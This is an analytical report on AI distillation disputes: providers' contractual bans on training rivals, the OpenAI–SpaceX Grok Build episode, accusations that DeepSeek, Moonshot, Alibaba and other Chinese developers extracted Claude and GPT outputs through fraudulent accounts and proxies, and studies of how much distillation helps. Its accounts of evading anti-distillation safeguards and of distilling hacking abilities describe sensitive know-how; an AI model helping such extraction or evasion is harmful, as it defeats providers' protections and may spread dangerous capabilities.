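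OpenAI then changed its mind. It extended the 12 November deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the product now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra model that OpenAI had meant to withhold. OpenAI said the agreement strengthens protections on how customers use its models and their outputs, and credited technical progress by both companies' teams. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

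The announcement didn't describe the protections either. They might prevent SpaceX from training Grok on the output of OpenAI's models in Grok Build, or they might be little more than a firmer promise not to. OpenAI could have found a technical way to address its distrust, or the cancellation could have been partly a way to get better terms.

OpenAI didn't give AI research risk as a reason for the cancellation. The closest it came was saying that advancing capabilities gave it "a new level of accountability" for how people use Astra. It linked that statement to a page on Astra's cyber capabilities, so the safety concern seems to have been hacking.

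### The exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies

In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a much broader ban, which covers any organisation controlled by owners in a region it doesn't serve, wherever the organisation operates. This includes companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region. Until then, a Chinese company could buy access to Claude through a subsidiary elsewhere, for example in Singapore, even though Anthropic had never offered Claude in China.

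Unlike the competing-model clause, the ownership exclusion applies whatever the customer's purpose, so a Chinese-owned shipping company loses access just as a Chinese AI developer does. The rule is part of Anthropic's commercial terms, which incorporate its policy on supported regions and require customers to help verify their identity. Ownership is also easier to prove than purpose, at least when the customer gives its real name.

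Anthropic argued that companies under Chinese control might have to share data or cooperate with China's intelligence services, and that their products could serve China's military. It also said they could use its models to advance their own AI development, through distillation and other techniques, and so compete with American and allied companies. This is the only decision described here in which a seller publicly gave a customer's AI progress as a reason for refusing access. But Anthropic was worried about which country would benefit, so the rule wouldn't have covered an American startup that made the same progress with Claude's help, though the startup might have breached its contract.

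### Whether the clauses would hold up in court

Model providers can usually cut off a customer without going to court. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend access if it reasonably believes that a customer is building a competing product, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. The customer can dispute the suspension, but has no access in the meantime. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching between cloud providers wouldn't help much, because they protect customers who leave a provider, not those the provider drops.

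Getting compensation from a customer who has already trained a model is harder. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A rival whose only fees were $125,000 for a million answers from Claude Opus 5 would owe at most that amount for the breach, however much its new model earned. But California law governs the terms for most customers, and the state's Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract can cap damages for an ordinary breach but not for deliberate injury. A customer who obtained access by fraud might therefore owe more.

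Anthropic could also ask for an order that the rival stop using the outputs, which the terms allow for. But it would have to show that the rival trained on them, and the evidence would mostly be on the rival's computers. Disputes over money go to private arbitration, in San Francisco or Dublin depending on where the customer is, so even a successful case might set no public precedent.

Copyright would be a more powerful tool than a contract because it binds even people who never agreed to it, but it probably doesn't cover an answer that Claude wrote on its own. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture made by an AI system. Anthropic also assigns its customers its rights in the outputs, "if any", on the condition that they keep to its terms. Anthropic could argue that a customer who broke the terms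 never received those rights, but the argument fails if there were no rights to assign.

A customer can in principle own an output without being free to train a model on it, although critics of the clauses question how. Owners often promise to limit what they do with their property. The closest precedent is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD sold telephone listings on disc under a licence that banned commercial use, and a buyer put them online for profit. A federal appeals court enforced the licence even though it assumed that the listings themselves could not be copyrighted.

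A federal court in California was less willing to enforce such terms in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, formerly Twitter, wanted to use its terms to stop Bright Data from copying and selling public posts. The judge held that X was trying to create a private copyright system over material that belonged to its users, and that federal copyright law didn't allow this. A rival could argue that Anthropic is doing the same with outputs it doesn't own. Anthropic's position looks stronger than X's, though, because it sets conditions on a paid service, much as ProCD did, while X was trying to control posts that anyone could read.

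Neither precedent helps against someone who never agreed to the terms. If a Claude customer publishes ten thousand of Claude's answers on a website and another developer collects them for training, that developer has no contract with Anthropic and has probably infringed no copyright. Anthropic could pursue the customer for supporting someone else's breach, but only if the customer meant to help or knew what would happen. Programmers also publish a lot of code written with Claude, so developers can hardly avoid training on some of its outputs.

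Customers could also object under competition law. California law voids contracts that stop people from engaging in a lawful business, and a ban on building competing products appears to do that. But the state's Supreme Court held in 2020, in *Ixchel v. Biogen*, that restraints between businesses are void only if they harm competition more than they promote it. Anthropic could argue that the clause protects its investment and that customers remain free to build competing models without Claude. American antitrust law seldom forces a company to deal with its rivals. European law would usually require proof that the seller dominates its market, which is difficult while several companies sell comparable models.

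The objection is stronger because all the leading sellers have similar clauses. A new developer can't avoid Anthropic's ban by going to OpenAI, Google or xAI, so the clauses together might protect all four from competition even if no single one does. The best answer is that developers can use open-weight models instead. Cursor built Composer 2 on one, and many have licences that allow commercial training. That answer would be much weaker if the best open models fell well behind the closed ones.

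Even an enforceable clause mainly restrains customers who want to stay on good terms with the seller. Stanford limited what others could do with Alpaca because it took OpenAI's terms seriously. Musk has admitted that xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs despite OpenAI's terms, which are much like xAI's own. OpenAI's notice about Cursor mentions no claim for damages over that training, and SpaceX now has access to more of OpenAI's models than Cursor had in August. Anthropic's later restriction on Fable 5 acts on the request itself, so it doesn't depend on the customer's honesty as a contract does. A contract is weakest against a company that opens accounts under false names, as Anthropic and OpenAI accuse several Chinese developers of doing.

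## The distillation accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and within days OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests, but DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model R1 started from, cost only about $5.6 million. Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value in one day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. If R1 owed much of its quality to OpenAI's models, its low cost was less alarming for American developers.

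### OpenAI's first accusation and DeepSeek's answer

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but didn't publish any. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and DeepSeek was one of the companies OpenAI investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft said how much data DeepSeek had taken or whether any of it was used to train R1.

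Users had already noticed that V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. Training on ChatGPT's answers could explain this, but so could training on ordinary web pages, because people had posted so many of those answers online.

DeepSeek's fullest reply came in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper along with the reviewers' comments and DeepSeek's responses. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 hadn't learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It said V3's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, so it could have trained V3 on them unintentionally.

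DeepSeek also tried its reinforcement learning method on Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it couldn't have been trained on that model's outputs. Qwen2-7B still became much better at mathematics. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs, but other groups' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method didn't need them. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning traces, so DeepSeek couldn't simply have saved them.

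This is a good defence of R1's reasoning, but the denial is narrower than the accusation. DeepSeek could have used OpenAI's models to write ordinary answers or to grade its own model's work, and its statement to the reviewers about reasoning examples would still be true. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the House Select Committee on China in April 2026 that R1 was the product of a distillation attack. He pointed out that DeepSeek's paper described using external data to improve the model, though that data didn't have to come from OpenAI.

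### Three American companies make accusations in February 2026

OpenAI went further in a memo to the same committee on 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said DeepSeek was using distillation to train R1's successor and had found "new, obfuscated methods" of evading OpenAI's defences. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, says the memo attributed these methods to DeepSeek employees. The memo was more specific than anything OpenAI had said in public a year earlier.

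OpenAI published the memo, according to *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) by FDD, a Washington think tank. FDD describes the outputs as stolen property, but OpenAI probably holds no copyright in them. OpenAI's stronger complaint is that DeepSeek broke its terms.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group published a report on distillation the same day, describing a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Google said it had noticed the campaign while it was in progress. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers all over the world, though Mahmood cites the report as evidence that Google has accused Chinese companies.

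Anthropic followed on 23 February with the most detailed accusation so far. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude. It traced the accounts through IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic said it had used the metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek and had matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot.

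For MiniMax, the timing of the requests matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch proves little by itself, because many ordinary customers also move to a new model on the first day. A link to named staff would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published the names. An employee could also use Claude without the employer's knowledge, though that is more plausible for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges than for MiniMax's 13 million.

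The content of the requests also points to a Chinese developer, though not to DeepSeek specifically. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. A company training a chatbot for the Chinese market needs such material, and few other customers do.

### The American government joins in

In April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of distilling American models through proxy accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the memo came shortly before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.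 Anthropic had named the same three companies in February, so the cable may simply have repeated Anthropic's findings.

Anthropic extended its accusations to Alibaba in a letter to two senators on 10 June, a day before a Senate Banking Committee hearing. It said operators affiliated with the company had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic also asked Congress to penalise Chinese developers that distil its models and to close loopholes in the controls on chip exports. These requests are a reason to look for other evidence, but they don't make Anthropic's figures false.

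American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting when distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. China's internet regulator didn't comment. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose distillation amounted to such theft.

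### The September advisory and its dates

On 8 September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their own findings in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They didn't say that Beijing had ordered the extraction.

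For each company, the advisory lists American models and the skills the company supposedly took from them. StepFun, for example, used nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4 model. Z.AI distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The range of models suggests the agencies had information from several American companies or intelligence of their own.

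The entry for DeepSeek has a problem with dates. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before most of the twelve existed.

| American models on the list | Released | DeepSeek versions they could have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | The original V3 and R1, and later ones |
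| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | February to April 2025 | The R1 update of May 2025 and later V3 updates |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | Later V3 updates, since the R1 update followed within a week |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | V3 updates from late August 2025 at the earliest |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, released in December 2025 |

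The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which aren't OpenAI model names. The first could mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second presumably means GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025. At most three of the twelve could therefore have contributed to the R1 that alarmed investors. Grok 4, GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the middle of 2025, when the period the agencies describe ends.

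The agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" as family names that include every later update. That would remove most of the contradiction, but the list would then provide almost no evidence about how DeepSeek made the original R1. Only the GPT-4 models are relevant to that, and they produced no separate reasoning traces for a student model to copy.

Other entries have similar faults. The advisory says MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim could be true only of a later update to M2. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. It also includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for one model. These mistakes look like the result of merging lists from several sources. They make the advisory poor evidence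 of which teacher model trained which student, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Buying that data would have added little, since even at the $25 per million tokens charged for Claude Opus 5, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000. The complaint makes more sense if "true cost" means what the American companies spent building the teacher models. DeepSeek's V3 report had already said that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

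### Anthropic's figures by company

In its second report, published two days after the advisory, Anthropic said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February and attributed the campaigns to them with high confidence. The totals it gave for five of them add up to about 190 million exchanges.

| Company | Anthropic's report | Period counted | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
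| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Not given | Over 150,000 | Unknown |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Unknown |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Not given | Over 13 million | Unknown |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
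| Zhipu | September 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but Anthropic counted DeepSeek's requests for only two weeks, during which DeepSeek sent more than three times Moonshot's daily average. DeepSeek's two-week total was also about 80 times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. DeepSeek may have greatly expanded its campaign, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising DeepSeek's traffic.

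Alibaba's total overlaps with the 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. If the letter's figure covered everything up to 5 June, Alibaba must have generated at least 122 million more exchanges by the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. That is possible, because Anthropic says the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic might also have attributed some of the earlier traffic to Alibaba only after it sent the letter.

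The number of exchanges doesn't show how many training examples a developer obtained. A coding agent can make dozens of requests on a single task, so a million exchanges may cover far fewer tasks. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Anthropic says Alibaba used what it collected to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't say how many of the 151 million exchanges ended up in the training data.

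The figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek are harder to interpret because both companies allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The customers saw Claude's answers and thought Kimi or DeepSeek had written them. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training, according to Anthropic. DeepSeek chose to relay requests from users of coding tools such as Claude Code.

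Relaying could also have been a cheap way to give customers better answers, and the two motives are compatible. Either way, the customers' secrets went to an American company. Anthropic says they included surveillance footage from a user it thinks was linked to the Chinese military, and working credentials for a Russian government database. Xiaomi also sent its users' conversations to Claude, but only to generate training data, and didn't pass Claude's answers back to the users.

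Anthropic and the agencies give different accounts of Moonshot's distillation. The agencies say in their advisory that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic says the vast majority of the relayed requests went to Opus. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up because the safeguards were too effective. Fable 5 went on sale in June, Anthropic suspended it three days later, and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Fable's outputs could have entered only the last weeks of K3's training.

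The September report names SenseTime and MiniMax but gives no totals for them. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms for those conversations. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect the customers' exchanges. This is plausible, but MiniMax could also have resold access to make money.

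### Research help in the same reports

Most of the accusations concern training data, but some describe Chinese developers using Claude for engineering work. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude for AI research and development "beyond distillation". The agencies report that MiniMax similarly used Claude Code to write, analyse and refine its internal software.

| Company | Alleged distillation | Alleged research help |
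|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Trained Qwen models on Claude's reasoning traces | Training infrastructure, reinforcement learning environments, research on model architecture |
| Zhipu | Collected and cleaned Claude's reasoning traces | Writing tasks and tests, filtering training data |
| SenseTime | Bought transcripts of other users' exchanges with Claude | Writing the distillation pipeline, launching and monitoring training runs |
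| Xiaomi | Trained on Claude's versions of its own users' sessions | Rebuilding coding environments from transcripts |
| MiniMax | Distilled Claude and Gemini to improve M2 | Writing and analysing internal software |

Zhipu's use of Claude is the hardest to classify. Zhipu had Claude judge model outputs as part of post-training, the stage that refines a model after pretraining. This was distillation if Zhipu trained on Claude's judgments, and research help if it didn't. Anthropic thinks Zhipu probably used Claude's outputs throughout its post-training pipeline, which suggests that it used Claude for both.

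Alibaba's case matters most for the pace of AI research. A better architecture or faster training software would improve every model that Alibaba trains afterwards, including those that learn nothing from Claude's text. But Anthropic gives no figures for this kind of work, such as how many engineers were involved or how much code Alibaba kept, and it doesn't say whether Claude's architecture research led to anything. Its description would fit anything from a few staff asking for help with experiments to a whole department relying on Claude every day.

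The numbers for distillation are better than those for research help, partly because distillation is easier to detect. Anthropic seems to have found the research help while investigating accounts it already suspected of distillation. It might never have noticed a developer that used Claude only for research help and was careful to use just a few accounts.

### What people outside the companies can check

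Nearly all the attribution rests on private data. Outsiders can't see the IP addresses, payment records or requests that Anthropic and OpenAI used, so they can't tell how often the two companies attribute an account to the wrong organisation. This is a serious problem because developers share proxy services. Anthropic says some of the accounts that Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February it described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

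TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found proxy services openly selling access to Claude on Taobao, GitHub and Telegram for as little as a tenth of the official price. This confirms that the market Anthropic describes is real, but it also means that many Chinese programmers use Claude through fraudulent accounts without training anything.

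The best evidence from outside the accusing companies is the Reuters review of Chinese documents, which found companies and universities using American models to make training data for Qwen and other systems. The Straits Times adds that official documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. The review shows that the practice is common in China, but not that Alibaba or DeepSeek ran covert campaigns, and some of the researchers may have obtained the outputs legitimately.

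In November Reuters reported that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The report relies on one unnamed person familiar with the matter, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, but it doesn't depend on Anthropic's records. If the person is right, Zhipu had been counting on outputs from rival models that it could no longer get.

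The accusation about relayed requests would be the easiest for outsiders to test, because anyone who used Kimi or DeepSeek through a coding tool last summer may still have the answers, and researchers could compare them with Claude's. The companies could settle more of the dispute by showing their logs to an independent auditor, but that would disclose customers' data and detection methods, which they have good reasons to protect.

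Anthropic and OpenAI benefit commercially if governments restrict their Chinese competitors. But the reports also embarrass Anthropic, which is admitting that one company got 151 million exchanges past its defences. Several competing companies have made similar accusations, though they share information with one another, so their reports are not fully independent.

On the evidence so far, several large Chinese developers very likely trained on the outputs of American models without permission. The case is strongest against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu, which both Anthropic and the agencies name. OpenAI has also said it disrupted an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of this effort to people associated with Moonshot. The exact totals are less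 certain because each depends on how one company classified its own traffic.

### How China and the companies responded

Most replies have come from the Chinese government. The six companies named in the advisory didn't respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models*. Alibaba hadn't answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, about the accusation in June either. The companies' silence doesn't amount to an admission, since a company facing possible sanctions has reason to say little.

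Moonshot told China's National Business Daily in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. This answers only part of the accusation, because Moonshot could have trained on Claude's outputs and still believe that its own work produced the gains.

China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory baseless the day after it came out. In the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, the ministry described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It accused Washington of using security agencies to protect private companies' profits, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese developers. It also objected to the "unfair terms" American companies use to exclude whole regions.

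The ministry defended distillation in general without addressing any particular campaign, whereas the Americans were complaining about false identities, stolen payment cards and broken contracts. The Foreign Ministry's reply was even vaguer. Its spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations, but said she hadn't read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026).

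Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects more convincingly that the advisory provided no evidence. The agencies listed models and skills without showing how they knew. Governments often withhold such details to protect their sources, but readers then have to take the findings on trust, and the mistakes about dates make that harder.

### The charge of inconsistency

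Critics in China and elsewhere say American developers are complaining about something they do themselves. If so, the accusers deserve less sympathy, though their accusations may still be true. The clearest example is Musk's admission that xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs, because xAI's Grok is one of the models that Chinese companies distilled, according to the advisory.

The Commerce Ministry's own example is weaker. The ministry says American companies have disclosed that they extensively distil Chinese models, and Nvidia, for one, has published training data that includes answers from DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, whereas Anthropic is complaining about breaches of its terms, which forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's outputs.

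Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote him as an independent expert in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, but Anthropic also accused SenseTime less than three months later. His complaint still has some merit, because Anthropic trained Claude on an enormous amount of other people's text, mostly without asking them, and now objects when others train models on Claude's output.

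Several of those people have sued. Universal Music Publishing Group, Concord and ABKCO have brought two cases accusing Anthropic of training Claude on song lyrics it copied without a licence. One covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide. The music company BMG has filed a third case. Anthropic replies that the training is fair use, an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, especially when the copy is used to make something new.

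Fair use is a better defense against the lawsuits than against the charge of inconsistency. Songwriters own the copyright in their lyrics, while Anthropic probably owns none in Claude's answers, so the songwriters have the stronger claim to control what others train on. Anthropic could reply that Claude isn't a substitute for a song, whereas Qwen competes directly with Claude. The publishers would dispute that Claude isn't a substitute, since people can ask a chatbot for lyrics instead of visiting a licensed site.

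Anthropic's better reply is that it objects to how the Chinese companies got the outputs, which it says was usually through fraud. A federal judge made a similar distinction in June 2025, in a lawsuit that authors had brought against Anthropic. He held that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

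## How much faster access makes a rival

Several Chinese developers very likely trained on the outputs of American models, but we can't infer from that how much better their own models became or how much earlier they were built. We need to estimate both how much it helps a follower catch up to a level others have already reached, and how much it moves the frontier, by helping somebody build a model better than any that exists or build it sooner. If a rival copied Claude perfectly on the day of its release, the rival would have caught up, but the best model in the world would be no better than before.

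Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways for a developer with little computing power to compete with those that have more. It can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models, mainly by training on their outputs (distillation). Only new methods could take it past the leaders. Copying and distillation mostly help it catch up, though a developer that has caught up needs a smaller discovery to get ahead. Research help from a leader's model can contribute to both inventing and catching up, because a rival can ask Claude to debug code for an original method as easily as for a copied one.

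### Early imitation copied style better than knowledge

In 2023 many people thought that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

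The students did much worse on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The researchers made a second training set by having ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers similar to those in the test.

| Model | Before imitation | After general conversations | After similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20% | 15% | 27% |
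| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31% | | |

Training on the general conversations made both students less accurate. Training on the similar questions closed 7 points of the 11-percentage-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT. The students learned mostly style from the conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. The crowd workers saw confident, well-organised answers and often missed the errors.

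These results are now mainly of historical interest. The students were small, the data was about a thousandth of the amount used in pretraining, and ChatGPT didn't produce reasoning traces. A rival in 2026 starts with a much stronger model and can collect far more text. But the advantage of targeted data still matters, because the Chinese campaigns reportedly concentrated on a few skills, such as coding and tool use.

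### Reasoning traces transfer much more

DeepSeek's experiments with its own model gave far better results. *DeepSeek-R1* reports how the student models trained on 800,000 samples scored on AIME (an American high-school mathematics competition), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
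| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

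None of the students matched R1 on these tests, but the 32-billion-parameter student came within about seven points on AIME. The most useful comparison for a rival is with the second-to-last row, a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps without any of R1's answers. That model scored about 26 points lower on AIME than the distilled student, so at that size distillation took less compute and produced a better model. DeepSeek thought reinforcement learning after distillation could have improved the students substantially, but it didn't add that step. Distillation also requires a model like R1 to exist first, and DeepSeek noted that advancing beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

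How the rival selects and prepares its data also matters a great deal. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments for *OpenThoughts*, usually fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples and changing one step of the preparation at a time. Taking questions from one or two good sources and sampling many answers to each helped. Filtering out wrong answers made no significant difference. Their final student, trained on 1.2 million examples, scored 53% on AIME 2025, compared with 38% for DeepSeek's student of the same size.

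The best teacher in those experiments was QwQ-32B, which scored lower than R1 on the relevant tests. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found the opposite. It used QwQ-32B and two versions of R1 to answer questions from the same OpenThoughts dataset. The newest R1, the strongest of the three, produced the best student, and QwQ-32B produced the worst. Differences in the students or the training may explain the conflicting results, but developers can't yet assume that the strongest model on sale is the best one to distil.

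*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) supports the case for weaker teachers. A student model with 14 billion parameters learned more from small teachers that wrote out their reasoning than from larger, more accurate ones that didn't. Students of weak teachers also came close to the results of reinforcement learning at a much lower cost. If this holds for large models, a rival that loses access to Claude could get much of the same benefit from an open model. But most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming puzzles, and Claude's lead may be larger in long tasks in which an agent uses tools.

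*The Distillation Game* (2026) used commercial models to teach a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student got 3% right after training on answers alone and between 52% and 55% after training on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The student scored below 1% before training, which is suspiciously low, so some of the gain may have come from learning how to set out an answer. On the harder MATH test, it scored 11% with answers alone and between 12% and 16% with traces, so a student this small couldn't learn everything its teachers could do.

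*DistillGuard* (2026) found that removing reasoning traces reduced the effectiveness of distillation on a mathematics test to 46% of its usual level, but had little effect on the other two tests. Hiding reasoning therefore protects some skills much better than others.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) looked more closely at what limits a student's performance. Its teacher solved each problem with several calls to a model, arranged in a branching structure. A student with 1.7 billion parameters still performed worse than the teacher when the researchers changed the mix of data, trained it for longer or adjusted more of its weights. Giving the teacher more calls almost always improved its performance, but the student's showed no clear trend. A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher.

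The larger model may have been better at the problems to begin with, so distillation may not explain all of its lead over the teacher. But the experiment shows that a student can score higher than its teacher. The companies accused of distilling Claude already train very large models, so size is a much smaller obstacle for them than it was for these students.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, gives a commercial example in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus model, and Lambert thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. Some of those versions were internal, so a customer couldn't have done the same.

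A rival can also distil first and then improve the student by reinforcement learning. Distillation provides a better starting point, and the rival's own training determines whether the student surpasses its teacher. Distillation could therefore indirectly help advance the frontier, but only if the rival has enough chips and good enough methods for the reinforcement learning.

### Dangerous abilities that weren't in the data

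Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that its own research had found distillation can also give a student model dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Its explanation is that distillation transfers general reasoning, which the student can apply to any subject.

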